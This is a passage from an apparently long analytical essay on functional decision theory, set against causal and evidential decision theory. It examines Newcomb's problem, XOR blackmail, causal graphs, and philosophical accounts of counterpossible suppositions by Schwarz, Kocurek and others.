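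Using it would reverse the verdict. Conditioning alongside an intervention has a standard meaning. According to *Formalizing Statistical Causality via Modal Logic* (2022), one intervenes first and conditions afterwards. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, give the corresponding formula:

P(y given z, after the intervention) = P(y and z, after the intervention) / P(z, after the intervention)

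Applying this to the table puts two-boxing ahead by $1,000. If Fiona sets the node to "one-box", box B is full in 99% of cases. She discards the other 1%, and every remaining case pays $1,000,000. If she sets it to "two-box", box B is full in only 1% of cases. She discards the other 99%, and every remaining case pays $1,001,000. Carl and Eve reach the same figures. The term is evidently a slip, since it conflicts with both the surrounding text and the totals, but an agent programmed with the displayed expression would take both boxes.

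MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, argue that the lack of conditioning explains FDT's verdict here. They represent FDT as an intervention on the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she does for each observation. They point out that a version of CDT that chose a rule in this way and did not condition on observations would also one-box, because the logical graph and the ordinary causal graph are the same in this problem. But Fiona one-boxes only if she does not condition and her graph also has the arrow to the prediction. Without the arrow, box B has a fixed probability f of being full. Her output on seeing a full box then matters only when the box is full, so two-boxing has an expected payoff f × $1,000 higher.

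In the twin prisoner's dilemma, MacDermott and colleagues find that the choice between a causal and a logical graph matters. Their twins have identical source code, which a computer compiles into a policy for each of them. One can interpret an intervention on the agent's policy as a change to the physical result of compiling her copy. The twin's policy then stays the same, the shared code is a common cause of both policies, and the agent defects. One can also interpret it as a change to how the code compiles in all cases. An arrow then runs from the agent's policy to her twin's, and she cooperates. The description of the problem fits both graphs, so one has to decide what intervening on a policy means before drawing either.

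### Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a different problem to the smoking lesion as a test of EDT, because in it the agent knows her own desires perfectly well. They call it XOR blackmail, after the logician's "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what the agent would do on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of the following holds:

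- there are no termites, and the agent will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- there are termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving it.

The letter explains all this. The agent receives it. Should she pay?

Eve pays. Given that the letter has arrived, paying would mean she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing would mean she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Carl refuses, because his act has no effect on the termites.

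In Fiona's graph, arrows run to the letter from the termites and from the output node for "letter received". The letter determines whether that node or the one for "no letter" controls her act. Her payoff depends on her act and on the termites. Neither output node has an arrow to the termites because, as Soares and Levinstein explain, her algorithm affects what the predictor does but not whether her house has termites.

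In an exchange of letters that MIRI published, Soares works through the possibilities. If Fiona's algorithm returns "pay", she gets no letter and loses $1,000,000 when she has termites, and gets the letter and loses $1,000 when she doesn't. If it returns "refuse", she gets the letter and loses $1,000,000 when she has termites, and loses nothing when she doesn't. Refusing is therefore better by (1 − t) × $1,000, where t is the probability of termites. Soares and Levinstein's published calculation also favors refusing, but by the full $1,000, because they charge a paying agent $1,000 even when she has termites and so gets no letter.

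The gap in cost between paying and refusing is much larger in the original version by Soares and Fallenstein. The agent is an AI system that trades on the stock market and faces a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal, and the blackmailer asks for $100 million. By the same reasoning, on average a policy of paying costs $100.2 million and a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million.

If the graph also had an arrow from the output node to the termites, so that there were none if the algorithm returned "pay" and some if it returned "refuse", Fiona would compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pay. Nobody would defend such an arrow, so XOR blackmail is among the easiest cases for FDT. But leaving the arrow out isn't enough to make her refuse. If she conditioned on having received the letter after intervening on her output node, she would still pay, just like Eve, because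 the letter would imply that there are no termites if she pays and that there are some if she refuses. Carl also conditions on the letter, but he refuses because he intervenes on his act, which comes after the letter and can't change what its arrival reveals.

Soares's correspondent raised this point, writing that the best strategy at the start is never to pay, but the best strategy given that a letter will arrive is to pay. Soares disagreed, replying that an agent should not update on the letter even while holding it, because paying never gets rid of termites.

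In another blackmail problem, the blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within a day, and she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Eve and Carl pay when the demand arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from Fiona's output node for "blackmailed" to the blackmailer's decision. When Fiona considers refusing, she therefore imagines that the blackmailer would never have started the program, and she refuses. If the blackmailer sometimes targets a refuser by mistake, the expected cost of refusing is $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance of a mistake. Fiona still refuses when that chance is 0.09%, which makes the cost $900, but she pays when it is 0.11%, which makes it $1,100.

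Without the arrow, she has a fixed chance b of being a target. Her expected cost is b × $1,000 if she pays and b × $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays whenever b is above zero.

### Where the agents get their models

Yudkowsky and Soares define P and G for each agent and then use them to evaluate the equations, so Fiona does not work out any of these arrows herself. For both blackmail problems, they describe her probabilities only as "defined in the obvious way". They also stipulate that the agents' models are accurate, since giving Eve a wrong description of the problem would be a poor test of her skill at making decisions.

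This is a fair way to compare decision rules, and Eve and Carl don't derive their models either. But unlike theirs, Fiona's model must correctly represent what would differ if her algorithm returned an act that it does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares make that judgement themselves in every example, before she begins to deliberate.

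## The view that the missing account is an open technical problem

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning is "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". But they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical" and expect further work to remove it. Several later defenders of the theory agree, though for different reasons.

### The reasons for setting the problem aside

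Yudkowsky and Soares first consider a way around the problem. An agent could ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is at least possible, instead of asking what would happen if her own function had a different output. She would work out how well she would do with each function on a list of alternatives and imitate the best. But Newcomb's predictor predicts the function she really uses, which is not on the list. For the prediction to match her choice, she must imagine the predictor treating her real function as though it behaved like one of the others. This again requires her to suppose that a function does something it does not do.

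Yudkowsky and Soares can't avoid such suppositions, so they argue that people already handle them. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT also needs only a narrow class of suppositions, such as how a prediction would change if the FDT algorithm had a different output. People also have some ability to notice when someone is predicting them and to think about how this affects their choices.

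Mathematicians' work is good evidence that people can reason while uncertain about mathematics. But a mathematician who supposes that an open conjecture is false is supposing something that may be true. When she supposes something she believes is false, she usually wants to derive a contradiction, and any contradiction will do. An agent that has worked out that its algorithm returns "one-box" must suppose that the algorithm returns "two-box" and derive only sensible consequences, such as an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about elliptic curves in a world where Fermat's last theorem is false is closer to what the agent needs, but it relies on an expert's sense of which theorems are connected.

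Limiting the task to questions about predictors makes it smaller but not much easier, because the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on the arrow from the output node to the prediction. Much of people's everyday skill at noticing predictions concerns predictions made after the act. For example, a borrower repays a loan partly because other lenders will hear about it, which is ordinary causation. A friend who lends because she can tell that the borrower will repay is a better example, and people do cope with such cases. This supports the claim that useful heuristics exist, but it doesn't show that they all follow from one consistent rule.

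### What Pearl's methods can and cannot supply

Yudkowsky and Soares's other reason is that CDT also takes a graph as an input. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher MacAskill (2019) objected that without an account of its counterfactuals, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied in the discussion below the essay that CDT is just as much a promissory note, because its users also have to get their causal structure from somewhere.

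Pearl's methods can recover a good part of a causal graph from data. Under standard assumptions, observation alone reveals which variables are directly linked and the direction of some of the arrows. Suppose A and C are each directly linked to B but not to each other. If A and C are independent but become correlated given B, then both arrows point into B. If A and C are correlated but become independent given B, the data fit three graphs equally well: a chain from A through B to C, the reverse chain, and a graph in which B causes both.

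Experiments can settle many questions that observation alone can't. Someone who only watched the sprinkler and the road would find no correlation between them, because the road is always wet. The farmer discovers the causal arrow from the sprinkler to the road by switching the sprinkler off on a clear day.

Experiments can't answer some causal questions either. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) prove that data from one of Pearl's three levels (seeing, doing and imagining) almost never determine the answers at the next. Suppose that half of all patients would recover if they took a drug, and half would recover if they didn't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and harm the other half. A trial would give the same result either way, so it can't show whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway. A follower of CDT usually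 doesn't need that answer, since equation (3) depends only on what tends to happen when someone in her position acts.

Demski doubts that causal structure is always easier to learn than logical structure, even though nobody can directly change a function's output to see what follows. He imagines a robot playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might more easily infer that it controls the copy than work out that the two run on different computers and are causally independent. This is plausible if the robot only watches what happens when it chooses in its usual way. But the standard test for causal influence is to set the act at random. If the robot and its copy each tossed their own coin for every move, their moves would match only half the time, and the robot would conclude that neither influences the other. Randomising the act disconnects it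 from the algorithm's usual output, which removes the dependence that FDT is meant to capture. Demski grants that if causal methods did yield a logical graph, this might be an "unprincipled accident".

One can still test a predictor by showing her different agents. If she correctly predicts one-boxers and two-boxers, including programs written for the test, then her prediction depends causally on which program she sees. The test would rule out that she judges by eye colour, and would show what she would predict if the agent ran a different program. Equation (4) instead requires knowing what she would predict if the same program returned a different output, and a theorist has to assume that the two predictions match. The assumption seems reasonable for Newcomb's predictor, but no experiment supports it directly.

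### Whether CDT also supposes impossibilities

Soares's bolder reply is that CDT also requires impossible suppositions. In the exchange MIRI published, he points out that a deterministic algorithm considers several acts but performs only one, and the others are inconsistent with a full enough description of the world. He thinks decision theorists should therefore argue about which impossibilities to imagine, and that CDT uses the wrong one when Death is a perfect predictor. A follower of CDT knows that she can't escape Death, yet her equation requires her to imagine arriving in Aleppo while he waits in Damascus.

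Soares illustrates the general idea with an agent who can take either $1 or $100. She is told that she will take the $100 if and only if a cosmic ray has hit her brain and reversed her choice, in which case she will also need a $1,000 hospital visit. A follower of EDT accepts the statement and takes the $1. A follower of CDT or FDT takes the $100 without any cosmic ray, so the statement was false. He thinks the purpose of a decision algorithm is to make bad outcomes inconsistent in this way.

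However, an agent can't determine from this idea which arrows to draw. In XOR blackmail with a perfect predictor, an agent who looked only for consistency with the letter she received would pay. Soares is surely right that she should not expect paying to rid her of termites, but he bases that on his knowledge of termites, not on a consistency test.

Schwarz denies that CDT involves impossible suppositions at all. He writes that the versions by Lewis, Joyce and the philosopher Brian Skyrms certainly do not, and that Pearl's plausibly does not either. Skyrms's version shows why. The agent lists the ways the world might be in respects that her act can't influence, K₁, K₂ and so on, and calculates

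EU(a) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × Σⱼ P(oⱼ given Kᵢ and a) × U(oⱼ)

In Newcomb's problem, K₁ is that box B is full and K₂ is that it is empty. Every combination of one of these with a choice describes a possible situation, even the rare one in which box B is full and the agent takes both boxes. The agent needs causal knowledge to draw up the list, but she never has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (2017), Schwarz argues that a CDT built on Pearl's models has three problems, and that fixing them leads back to roughly the theories of Lewis and Skyrms. If so, doubts about what an intervention is do little to undermine CDT.

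Soares and Schwarz have different kinds of impossibility in mind. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together rule out every act but one. An agent who supposes that she does something else must also suppose some change to the past or the laws, such as a slightly different history, a tiny breach of a law, or a cosmic ray in her own circuits. The act itself is still possible, but the same function can't give a different output on the same input, whatever else she supposes.

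Determinism does create difficulties for CDT. Adam Elga imagines an agent who is confident of a deterministic theory, wants only to speak the truth, and is asked whether the theory is true. If the theory and the past imply that she will say "yes", then when she holds the past fixed and supposes that she says "no", the theory is false in the scenario she imagines, and "no" is the correct answer there. Elga argues that theories which evaluate acts by supposing them can't require her both to say "yes" here and to two-box in Newcomb-like problems. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that what CDT recommends can depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform each act, and uses this to avoid one of the assumptions in Elga's proof. Their dispute is about what to hold fixed when supposing a different act, and neither of them needs to make sense of a false statement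 of arithmetic.

Demski tried to show that CDT faces that problem too. He argued that if physics is mathematics, then suppositions about physical events are ultimately suppositions about mathematics. Another commenter replied that one can model physics as a system whose state changes according to fixed rules. The question of what would happen if the state suddenly changed is then well defined, even though the change would break a physical law. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. The concession was significant because he had written that the difficulty of specifying logical counterfactuals would seem "damning" if some other approach could avoid it. He had also argued that EDT can't avoid it, since an agent that can prove what it will do has trouble conditioning on doing anything else.

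The dispute resumed in 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT gives no recommendation for any decision problem, and quoted Schwarz to show that CDT doesn't have the same problem. One reader replied that causal graphs are hardly better founded, because Pearl's definitions are ultimately circular. They explain causes in terms of interventions, which themselves seem to be a kind of cause. Another reader asked whether there is any fact about which possible world is closest to ours, as Lewis's account requires.

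These are real gaps in the theory of causation, and a defender of FDT can fairly say that CDT has unfinished foundations too. But the farmer can test what his sprinkler does without a definition of intervention, and Lewis's notion of closeness can give a clear answer about a box that someone filled yesterday even if the notion is vague. A follower of FDT has no such test to settle a disagreement about an arrow from the output node.

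### FDT as an umbrella term

Demski also defends the vagueness of FDT. As he understands it, Yudkowsky and Soares meant the name as an umbrella term for a family of theories developed at MIRI, so they left the details open "partly by design". For something more precise, he recommends updateless decision theory (UDT), the theory in this family that began with Dai's proposal. UDT judges a policy by its expected utility according to the agent's prior, the probabilities she assigned before observing anything.

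Vaniver, a commenter who worked at MIRI and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, gave an example in the same discussion. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, with $2 to win or $1 to lose. If the agent wins, the predictor pays only if it predicts that she would have paid after losing. The agent loses and must decide whether to pay. Under her prior, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. According to UDT, she should therefore pay, although she now knows that paying will cost her $1 and gain her nothing.

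Demski says that this standard is perfectly clear for single-player extensive-form games. Such a game is a tree of moves by one player and by chance, in which the player must choose the same way at any two points she can't tell apart. Game theorists often require a strategy to be best from every later point in the tree as well as from the start. UDT drops that requirement. Demski notes that none of this involves logical counterfactuals.

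Drawing Vaniver's bet as such a tree, though, requires a decision about how to represent the predictor. A natural way is to have the predictor simulate the agent losing, and to count the simulation's choice as a move by the agent, who can't tell whether she is in the simulation. One choice then settles both moves, so whoever draws the tree has in effect added an arrow from the output node to the prediction. The twin prisoner's dilemma requires a similar decision. If a single player moves in both rooms, she does best to cooperate. If the twins are two players, the problem is no longer a single-player game, and Demski acknowledges that his standard doesn't cover games with several players, or uncertainty about logical facts. So a theorist can use the standard to judge policies once she has decided what depends on what, but it doesn't help her decide that.

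MacAskill allows that "with very major work" someone might produce a version of FDT that specifies when one process depends on another. He doubts the work would be worthwhile, because he thinks any version would sometimes tell an agent to accept a guaranteed loss, as Vaniver's bettor does. Demski treats the more difficult predictors as further requirements for an account of logical counterfactuals. He writes that researchers can already get an agent to one-box with a strong predictor, and can then look for ways to extend this to weaker ones.

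### Whether the graph is subjective

There may be no uniquely correct graph. Demski points out that Bayesians already accept that the probabilities in a decision problem are not objective facts, and suggests that logical counterfactuals may be subjective too. He doesn't claim this solves the problem, since "greater indeterminacy is still worse". A reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) tentatively reached a similar view, that subjunctive dependence exists "in the map, and not the territory", meaning in the agent's model and not in the world.

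The essay assumes the dependence in Newcomb's problem and concludes that one-boxing must then be correct. To make the assumption plausible, it compares the predictor to someone predicting a calculator's answer to 34 + 42, who seems to need to know what function the calculator computes. But a person who saw the calculator display 76 for the same sum yesterday can predict today's answer without knowing how to add.

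Subjective probabilities can still be criticised, because they have to be consistent with one another and people who start with different priors often come to agree as evidence accumulates. Logical graphs don't seem to have comparable checks. Suppose two agents know the predictor's record and agree about every physical fact, but only one draws an arrow from her output node to the prediction. Both expect the prediction to match what they do, so no later observation will favour one graph over the other. The agent without the arrow takes both boxes and follows equation (4) exactly. If graphs are purely subjective, a functional decision theorist has no grounds for telling her she has made a mistake.

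Supporters and critics of FDT draw different graphs for the same case. MacAskill describes a physical trait that makes people tend to one-box, and an agent who inspects the trait and fills the box accordingly. He presumes that a follower of FDT would one-box, because an agent is now making a prediction. Vaniver disagrees. The simplest graph Vaniver can construct puts the trait upstream of the decision, and Vaniver asks, "are we making different graphs?" Vaniver had already written that FDT can handle any realistic form of dependence, and that the only difficulty is turning the English description of a problem into a graph.

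### Replacing the graph with practical tests

Two defences from July 2026 try to do without a general theory of logical counterfactuals. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* leaves that subject to specialists and concentrates on predictors who simulate the agent perfectly. The agent and the simulation then run the same algorithm on the same input and must return the same output, so there is little to dispute about the arrow. In the comments, one reader concedes that many of the interesting problems need some "spirit of FDT" that nobody has formalised well.

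*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* accepts that FDT is not fully defined and offers a replacement. The agent starts with the act CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that are isomorphic to her own decision process, meaning they turn the same inputs into the same outputs once the labels are matched. She works out how well she could do by choosing as though her choice also set the output of such a process, allowing for the probability that the match is not real. If choosing this way does better than the CDT act, she chooses this way instead.

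For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that Newcomb's predictor runs a perfect simulation of her, and that otherwise the contents of box B have nothing to do with her choice. One-boxing gains $999,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second. On average she gains 0.01 × $999,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $9,000, so she one-boxes. If the predictor instead checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, the agent finds no isomorphism and takes both boxes.

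To find an isomorphism, she can compare source code, run two programs on many inputs to look for one where their outputs differ, or test a predictor in randomised trials. This gives her a rule for drawing arrows, which Yudkowsky and Soares did not provide, and it works well for copies and for different programs that do the same job. The essay says that it ignores counterpossibles entirely, but acknowledges in a footnote that all but one of the decisions an agent analyses will start from a false premise. The tests show how two processes behaved on the inputs they received. The essay also counts partial matches, such as two negotiators from the same culture who respond alike to low offers. Testing them on many offers could confirm that they usually agree, but not that if one had reasoned her way to a different answer on a particular occasion, the other would have done so too.

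## The view that a false mathematical supposition cannot carry probabilities

Under equation (4), an agent works out how likely each outcome would be if her algorithm returned something it does not return. Schwarz doubts that such probabilities exist. In his 2018 referee report, he wrote that "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions". He gave three arguments for this, and added that a theorem Yudkowsky and Soares rely on does not cover their theory. Kocurek replied to part of this in 2024. Both philosophers also suggest ways to avoid impossible suppositions, which equation (4) requires as written.

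### Everything follows from a falsehood

To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one, and derives a prime larger than it. She accepts each step, including the absurd last one. Schwarz asks what would happen if the suppositions in FDT worked the same way:

1. If B is mathematically derivable from A, then B would be the case if A were.
2. Anything at all is derivable from a mathematical falsehood.
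3. An agent who follows FDT supposes a mathematical falsehood whenever she considers an output that her algorithm does not return.

It follows that if the algorithm returned "two-box", box B would be empty, but also that it would contain a million dollars and, he adds, a round square. A false sum leads to the same kind of contradiction in a few steps. If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, then 7336 would equal 3159, because the sum is also 7336. Subtracting 3159 from both sides gives 4177 = 0, and dividing by 4177 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying by a million gives 1,000,000 = 0, so a box containing $1,000,000 would also be empty.

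Many philosophers accept this conclusion for every counterpossible. Kocurek's survey *Counterpossibles* calls them vacuists. They have to explain why "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger" sounds false. Timothy Williamson's explanation is that people follow a rule of thumb: if B and C are incompatible, treat "if A, then B" and "if A, then C" as incompatible too. Squaring the circle obviously wouldn't have helped Hobbes end hunger, so people reject the claim that he would have ended it. But the rule is reliable only when A is possible. Williamson's explanation, if correct, weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal to human skill at such reasoning. Someone who feels sure that box B would be empty, and therefore not full, may be applying the rule to an impossible supposition, where it is unreliable.

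Nonvacuists think that some counterpossibles are false, so they reject premise 1. *Against Vacuism* argues that people ordinarily make room for a counterfactual supposition by giving up background assumptions, and that they can do the same in mathematics. For example, someone who imagines the farmer's sprinkler running gives up her belief that he left it off. A mathematician doing a proof by contradiction keeps all her axioms because she wants to reach a contradiction. An agent who imagines that the sum is 3159 should therefore give up her belief that it is 7336, which blocks the derivation above.

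Giving up that one belief isn't enough, though. She also believes that 6288 + 1047 is 7335, and that adding one to either number adds one to the sum. Together these give her 7336 again. She has to abandon one of them, and the supposition doesn't determine which.

The most common nonvacuist theory adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. Kocurek reports that most metaphysicians find these harmless, because they treat worlds as abstract objects such as sets of sentences. A set can contain "the algorithm returns two-box" and "box B is empty" without containing everything that follows from them. "If A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds at the nearest worlds where A holds, whether or not those worlds are possible. This avoids positing anything like a round square, but it requires a measure of nearness for impossible worlds. A follower of FDT needs the world with "two-box" and an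 empty box to be nearer than the one with "two-box" and a full box. Kocurek says philosophers have proposed several measures, "with varying success".

### Certainty about arithmetic

Schwarz next argues from the laws of probability. Suppose that an agent's algorithm returns "one-box", and she imagines that it returns "two-box". Presumably she stays certain of the elementary axioms of arithmetic, since if she were no longer sure whether 0 = 1, "all bets are off". She is also certain of "two-box", because she is supposing it. But the axioms entail "one-box", and the laws of probability require her to be certain of anything that follows from claims she is certain of. If she is therefore certain of "one-box" too, she breaks another law, because her probabilities for two incompatible claims add up to 2 and the laws don't allow a total above 1.

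This matters because an expected utility is an average. If "box B is full" and "box B is empty" both had probability 1, the expected utility of two-boxing would be $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000, which is more than two-boxing can pay.

Part of the problem arises before the agent supposes anything. Someone halfway through a long sum is certain of the axioms but unsure of something they entail. Yudkowsky and Soares build this kind of uncertainty into FDT when they give 7336 most but not all of the probability. A defender can fairly reply that everyone who is uncertain about mathematics breaks the same law. But that uncertainty ends when the calculation is finished, whereas an FDT agent may have to suppose "two-box" after proving "one-box".

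Kocurek answers the objection by distinguishing the agent's use of words such as "not" and "and" from the theorist's. The agent may use them in an unusual way in her own thinking, but the theorist describing her uses them in the standard way to state the laws of probability. For example, an intuitionist logician, who doesn't accept that every claim is either true or not true, may be less than certain of "A or not A" in her own sense of "not". The theorist can still give "A or not A" probability 1 in the standard sense of "not", because at any world either A holds or it doesn't.

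He applies this to the most extreme case, an agent who supposes that A and not-A are both true. We can picture the world she imagines as a list of sentences that includes both "A" and "not A". When the theorist says "not A", he means that "A" is missing from the list.

| On the supposition of "A and not A" | In the agent's sense | In the theorist's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 1 | 1 |
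| Probability of not-A | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of A and not-A | 1 | 0 |

The theorist's column obeys the laws of probability, since A and not-A add up to 1, while the agent's column would break them if they applied to her use of the words. Similarly, in the arithmetical case, a list can contain the axioms and "two-box" but leave out "one-box", and the theorist can coherently distribute probabilities over such lists.

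This answers the charge of incoherence well, but coherence rules out very little. The theorist can put all the probability on lists that pair "two-box" with an empty box, or all of it on lists that pair "two-box" with a full one. He can even use a list on which the box is both full and empty, which has no definite payoff. Something else has to determine which lists the agent should give probability to.

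### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek prefers an account that needs no impossible worlds. The sentence "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would also be planets" illustrates the account. In 2006 astronomers redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto, partly because many similar objects would otherwise have qualified. The sentence is true if one imagines a looser definition, but false if one keeps the present definition and imagines a change in Pluto itself.

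In *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, Kocurek and Jerzak argue that suppositions which break the laws of logic are informative only when read as changing what some word means. For example, a description of how revolutionaries would react if France both were and were not a monarchy is definite only if "not" or "and" has changed its meaning. If every word keeps its standard meaning, Kocurek and Jerzak agree with the vacuists that anything would follow. They suggest that the account extends to other counterpossibles.

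One can suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 3159 by letting "+" stand for a function that gives 3159 for these two numbers and matches addition everywhere else. Such a function exists, so the supposition is consistent. But reinterpreting "+" doesn't change how a calculator in Tokyo works, and it still displays 7336. To get 3159 on its screen, one must also imagine a world where the calculator computes the new function. Kocurek's method allows for this because the agent considers pairs, each made up of an interpretation and a world. She looks at pairs that make the "if" part of a conditional true and checks whether the "then" part is true in them.

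In Newcomb's problem, at least two such pairs make "my algorithm returns two-box" true for an agent who in fact one-boxes. In one pair, the agent computes a different function while the predictor still models the old one, so box B is probably full. In the other, the predictor also models the new function, so the box is probably empty. The agent should take both boxes if she uses the first pair and one box if she uses the second. Choosing between the pairs amounts to deciding whether to draw an arrow from the output node to the prediction.

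Kocurek acknowledges that his theory is incomplete here. He writes that agents consider only "reasonable" reinterpretations and that context determines which ones are reasonable, so in a sense the problem "lingers". He suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs or measures of nearness earn the most utility in typical situations. But a trainer would have to decide how to score the agents' performance. Two-boxing does better if the trainer scores only the occasions when an agent sees a full transparent box, while one-boxing does better if the trainer also counts how often each kind of agent gets to see a full box.

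### Setting a variable instead of supposing a sentence

For simplicity, Kocurek writes FDT with counterfactuals instead of a graph, and says the difference won't matter for his purposes. But it does matter for the objection about arithmetic, because an agent who uses equation (4) sets a variable to "two-box" instead of conditioning on the sentence "my algorithm returns two-box", and the result is always a probability function.

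The reason is how a graph stores probabilities. The probability of any complete combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable, and each factor is the probability of that variable's value given the values of the variables pointing to it. The do operator deletes the factor for the variable it sets and keeps the others. In Newcomb's problem, setting the output node to "two-box" leaves a 99% chance that box B is empty and a 1% chance that it is full, which add up to 100%. Suppose the graph also had a variable for the axioms of arithmetic, with probability 1 and an arrow to the output node. The do operator would delete the factor by which the axioms determine the output but keep the axioms' own probability, so the agent could be certain of both the axioms and "two-box" without breaking any law of probability.

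So equation (4) escapes the objection, but only because the graph leaves out the logic that gave rise to it. The graph treats "two-box" as one of the values the variable can take, and doesn't record that this value is mathematically impossible. It connects the output to other mathematical facts only where someone has drawn an arrow. Suppose the predictor runs a program that looks different from the agent's but provably returns the same output, and whoever draws the graph gives this program its own node but forgets the arrow. When the agent sets her own node to "two-box", the predictor's stays at "one-box". Her probabilities are still coherent, but she takes both boxes. Whoever draws the graph has to turn every relevant proof into an arrow by hand, and the calculation will not reveal an omission.

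Some philosophers have independently put mathematical facts into graphs. On the grounding accounts in Kocurek's survey, a causal model can include nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise, with arrows from each fact to the facts that hold because of it. These accounts are the closest to equation (4). Kocurek thinks that arguably no single graph of this kind works in every case, and that theorists should develop graphs for particular applications.

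### What the algorithm would return elsewhere

When someone imagines that the farmer turned on his sprinkler on Tuesday, it is fairly clear what to hold fixed, because the supposition is about one event at one time. The supposition in FDT is about a function, which any number of agents might compute at any time. Schwarz returned to this in a 2022 discussion of pilots who follow FDT and vote on whether to fly on or divert. They have voted to fly on in every round so far. If FDT advised them to divert, he says, presumably they would all have voted to divert in the earlier rounds too, and would no longer be in the air.

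In his report, he puts the question in general terms. Suppose FDT returns B in problem P and B′ in problem P′. If it returned A in P instead, would it still return B′ in P′? If not, an agent may choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

Two small problems show how much can depend on this. Ann can keep $100 or give it up so that Ben receives $300. In another room, Ben can keep $120 or give it up so that Ann receives $400. Both follow FDT, and each cares only about their own money. Because the amounts differ, their algorithm has different inputs in the two rooms. Suppose it returns "keep" in both. Ann now imagines it returns "give" in her room. If Ben's output would stay the same, she gets nothing by giving and $100 by keeping, so she keeps. If his output would change too, she gets $400 by giving, so she gives. If his output would change with probability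 s, giving has an expected value of s × $400, and she should give if s is above 0.25.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this, since equation (4) has a separate node for each input. In the transparent Newcomb problem, Fiona intervenes on the node for a full box and leaves the node for an empty box alone. By that standard, Ann should hold Ben's output fixed and keep her money. But they draw the opposite conclusion about a woman who hates exercise. Getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to her and takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and skipping a visit is worth $1,000. They write that Fiona will go today, because next week's decision is similar and she should expect to make it the same way. If it takes 36 visits and all 36 outputs change together, going is worth $1,000,000 and skipping is worth $36,000. If only today's output changes and she would skip the other visits, going today costs her $1,000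 and gains her nothing. Next week's inputs will include another week of memories, so the argument works only if the graph has an arrow between the output nodes for different inputs, or if a rule treats slightly different inputs as the same.

Choosing a policy, as in the version of FDT that they prefer, helps when the agent might see either of the two problems, but it doesn't help Ann. If her policy covers Ben's room too, the best one for her is for Ann to keep and Ben to give, which is worth $500. By the same method, Ben will work out that the best policy is for Ben to keep and Ann to give. Ann and Ben can't both be right about what the algorithm returns. If Ann's policy covers only her own room, she still has to ask whether Ben's output would change.

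Reinterpretation doesn't settle the matter either. Ann can make her supposition true by letting the name of her algorithm stand for a function that differs from the algorithm only in her room, or for one that differs in both rooms.

### Joyce's theorem

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem, which derives the maximising of expected utility from axioms, covers FDT as well as CDT because it leaves open how to interpret the "if" in equation (1). Schwarz replies that the theorem doesn't leave this completely open. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, writes P(X‖C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C. The suppositions must include all the agent's acts, and for each of them:

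- P(·‖C) is a probability function;
- P(C‖C) = 1;
- P(X‖C) is at least as great as P(X and C).

Schwarz argues that FDT violates the first two of Joyce's conditions. The first violation is his objection about arithmetic, which equation (4) avoids. The second occurs in blackmail cases, because FDT evaluates an act by supposing an output, and that output may make the act unlikely. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the blackmailer targets an agent who would refuse only 0.09% of the time. So on the supposition that Fiona's algorithm returns "refuse", the probability that she actually refuses a demand is 0.0009, whereas Joyce's second condition requires it to be 1.

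A functional decision theorist could probably repair this by treating outputs as the acts. The supposition would then be "my algorithm returns refuse", which the do operator makes certain, and the third condition also holds for the do operator. But one of Joyce's axioms requires that an agent's beliefs stay the same when she supposes something she is already certain of. For example, Fiona might be looking at a full transparent box and be certain that her algorithm returns "one-box". Supposing that it does should leave her certain that the box is full, but in her calculation the chance that it is full is 99%. The axiom holds only for the probabilities she had before she looked. The repaired theorem would therefore support one-boxing as a plan made in advance. Causal decision theorists can accept that and still deny that she should stick to the plan once she sees the million.

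A different theorem may suit equation (4) better. Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, start with an agent's preferences among interventions that set some variables to chosen values. If the preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms, the agent chooses as if she had a set of equations linking the variables, a probability for every setting of the outside factors, and a utility for every outcome. Halpern and Piermont have ordinary causes in mind, such as the effect of interest rates on employment, but their proof doesn't depend on what the variables stand for.

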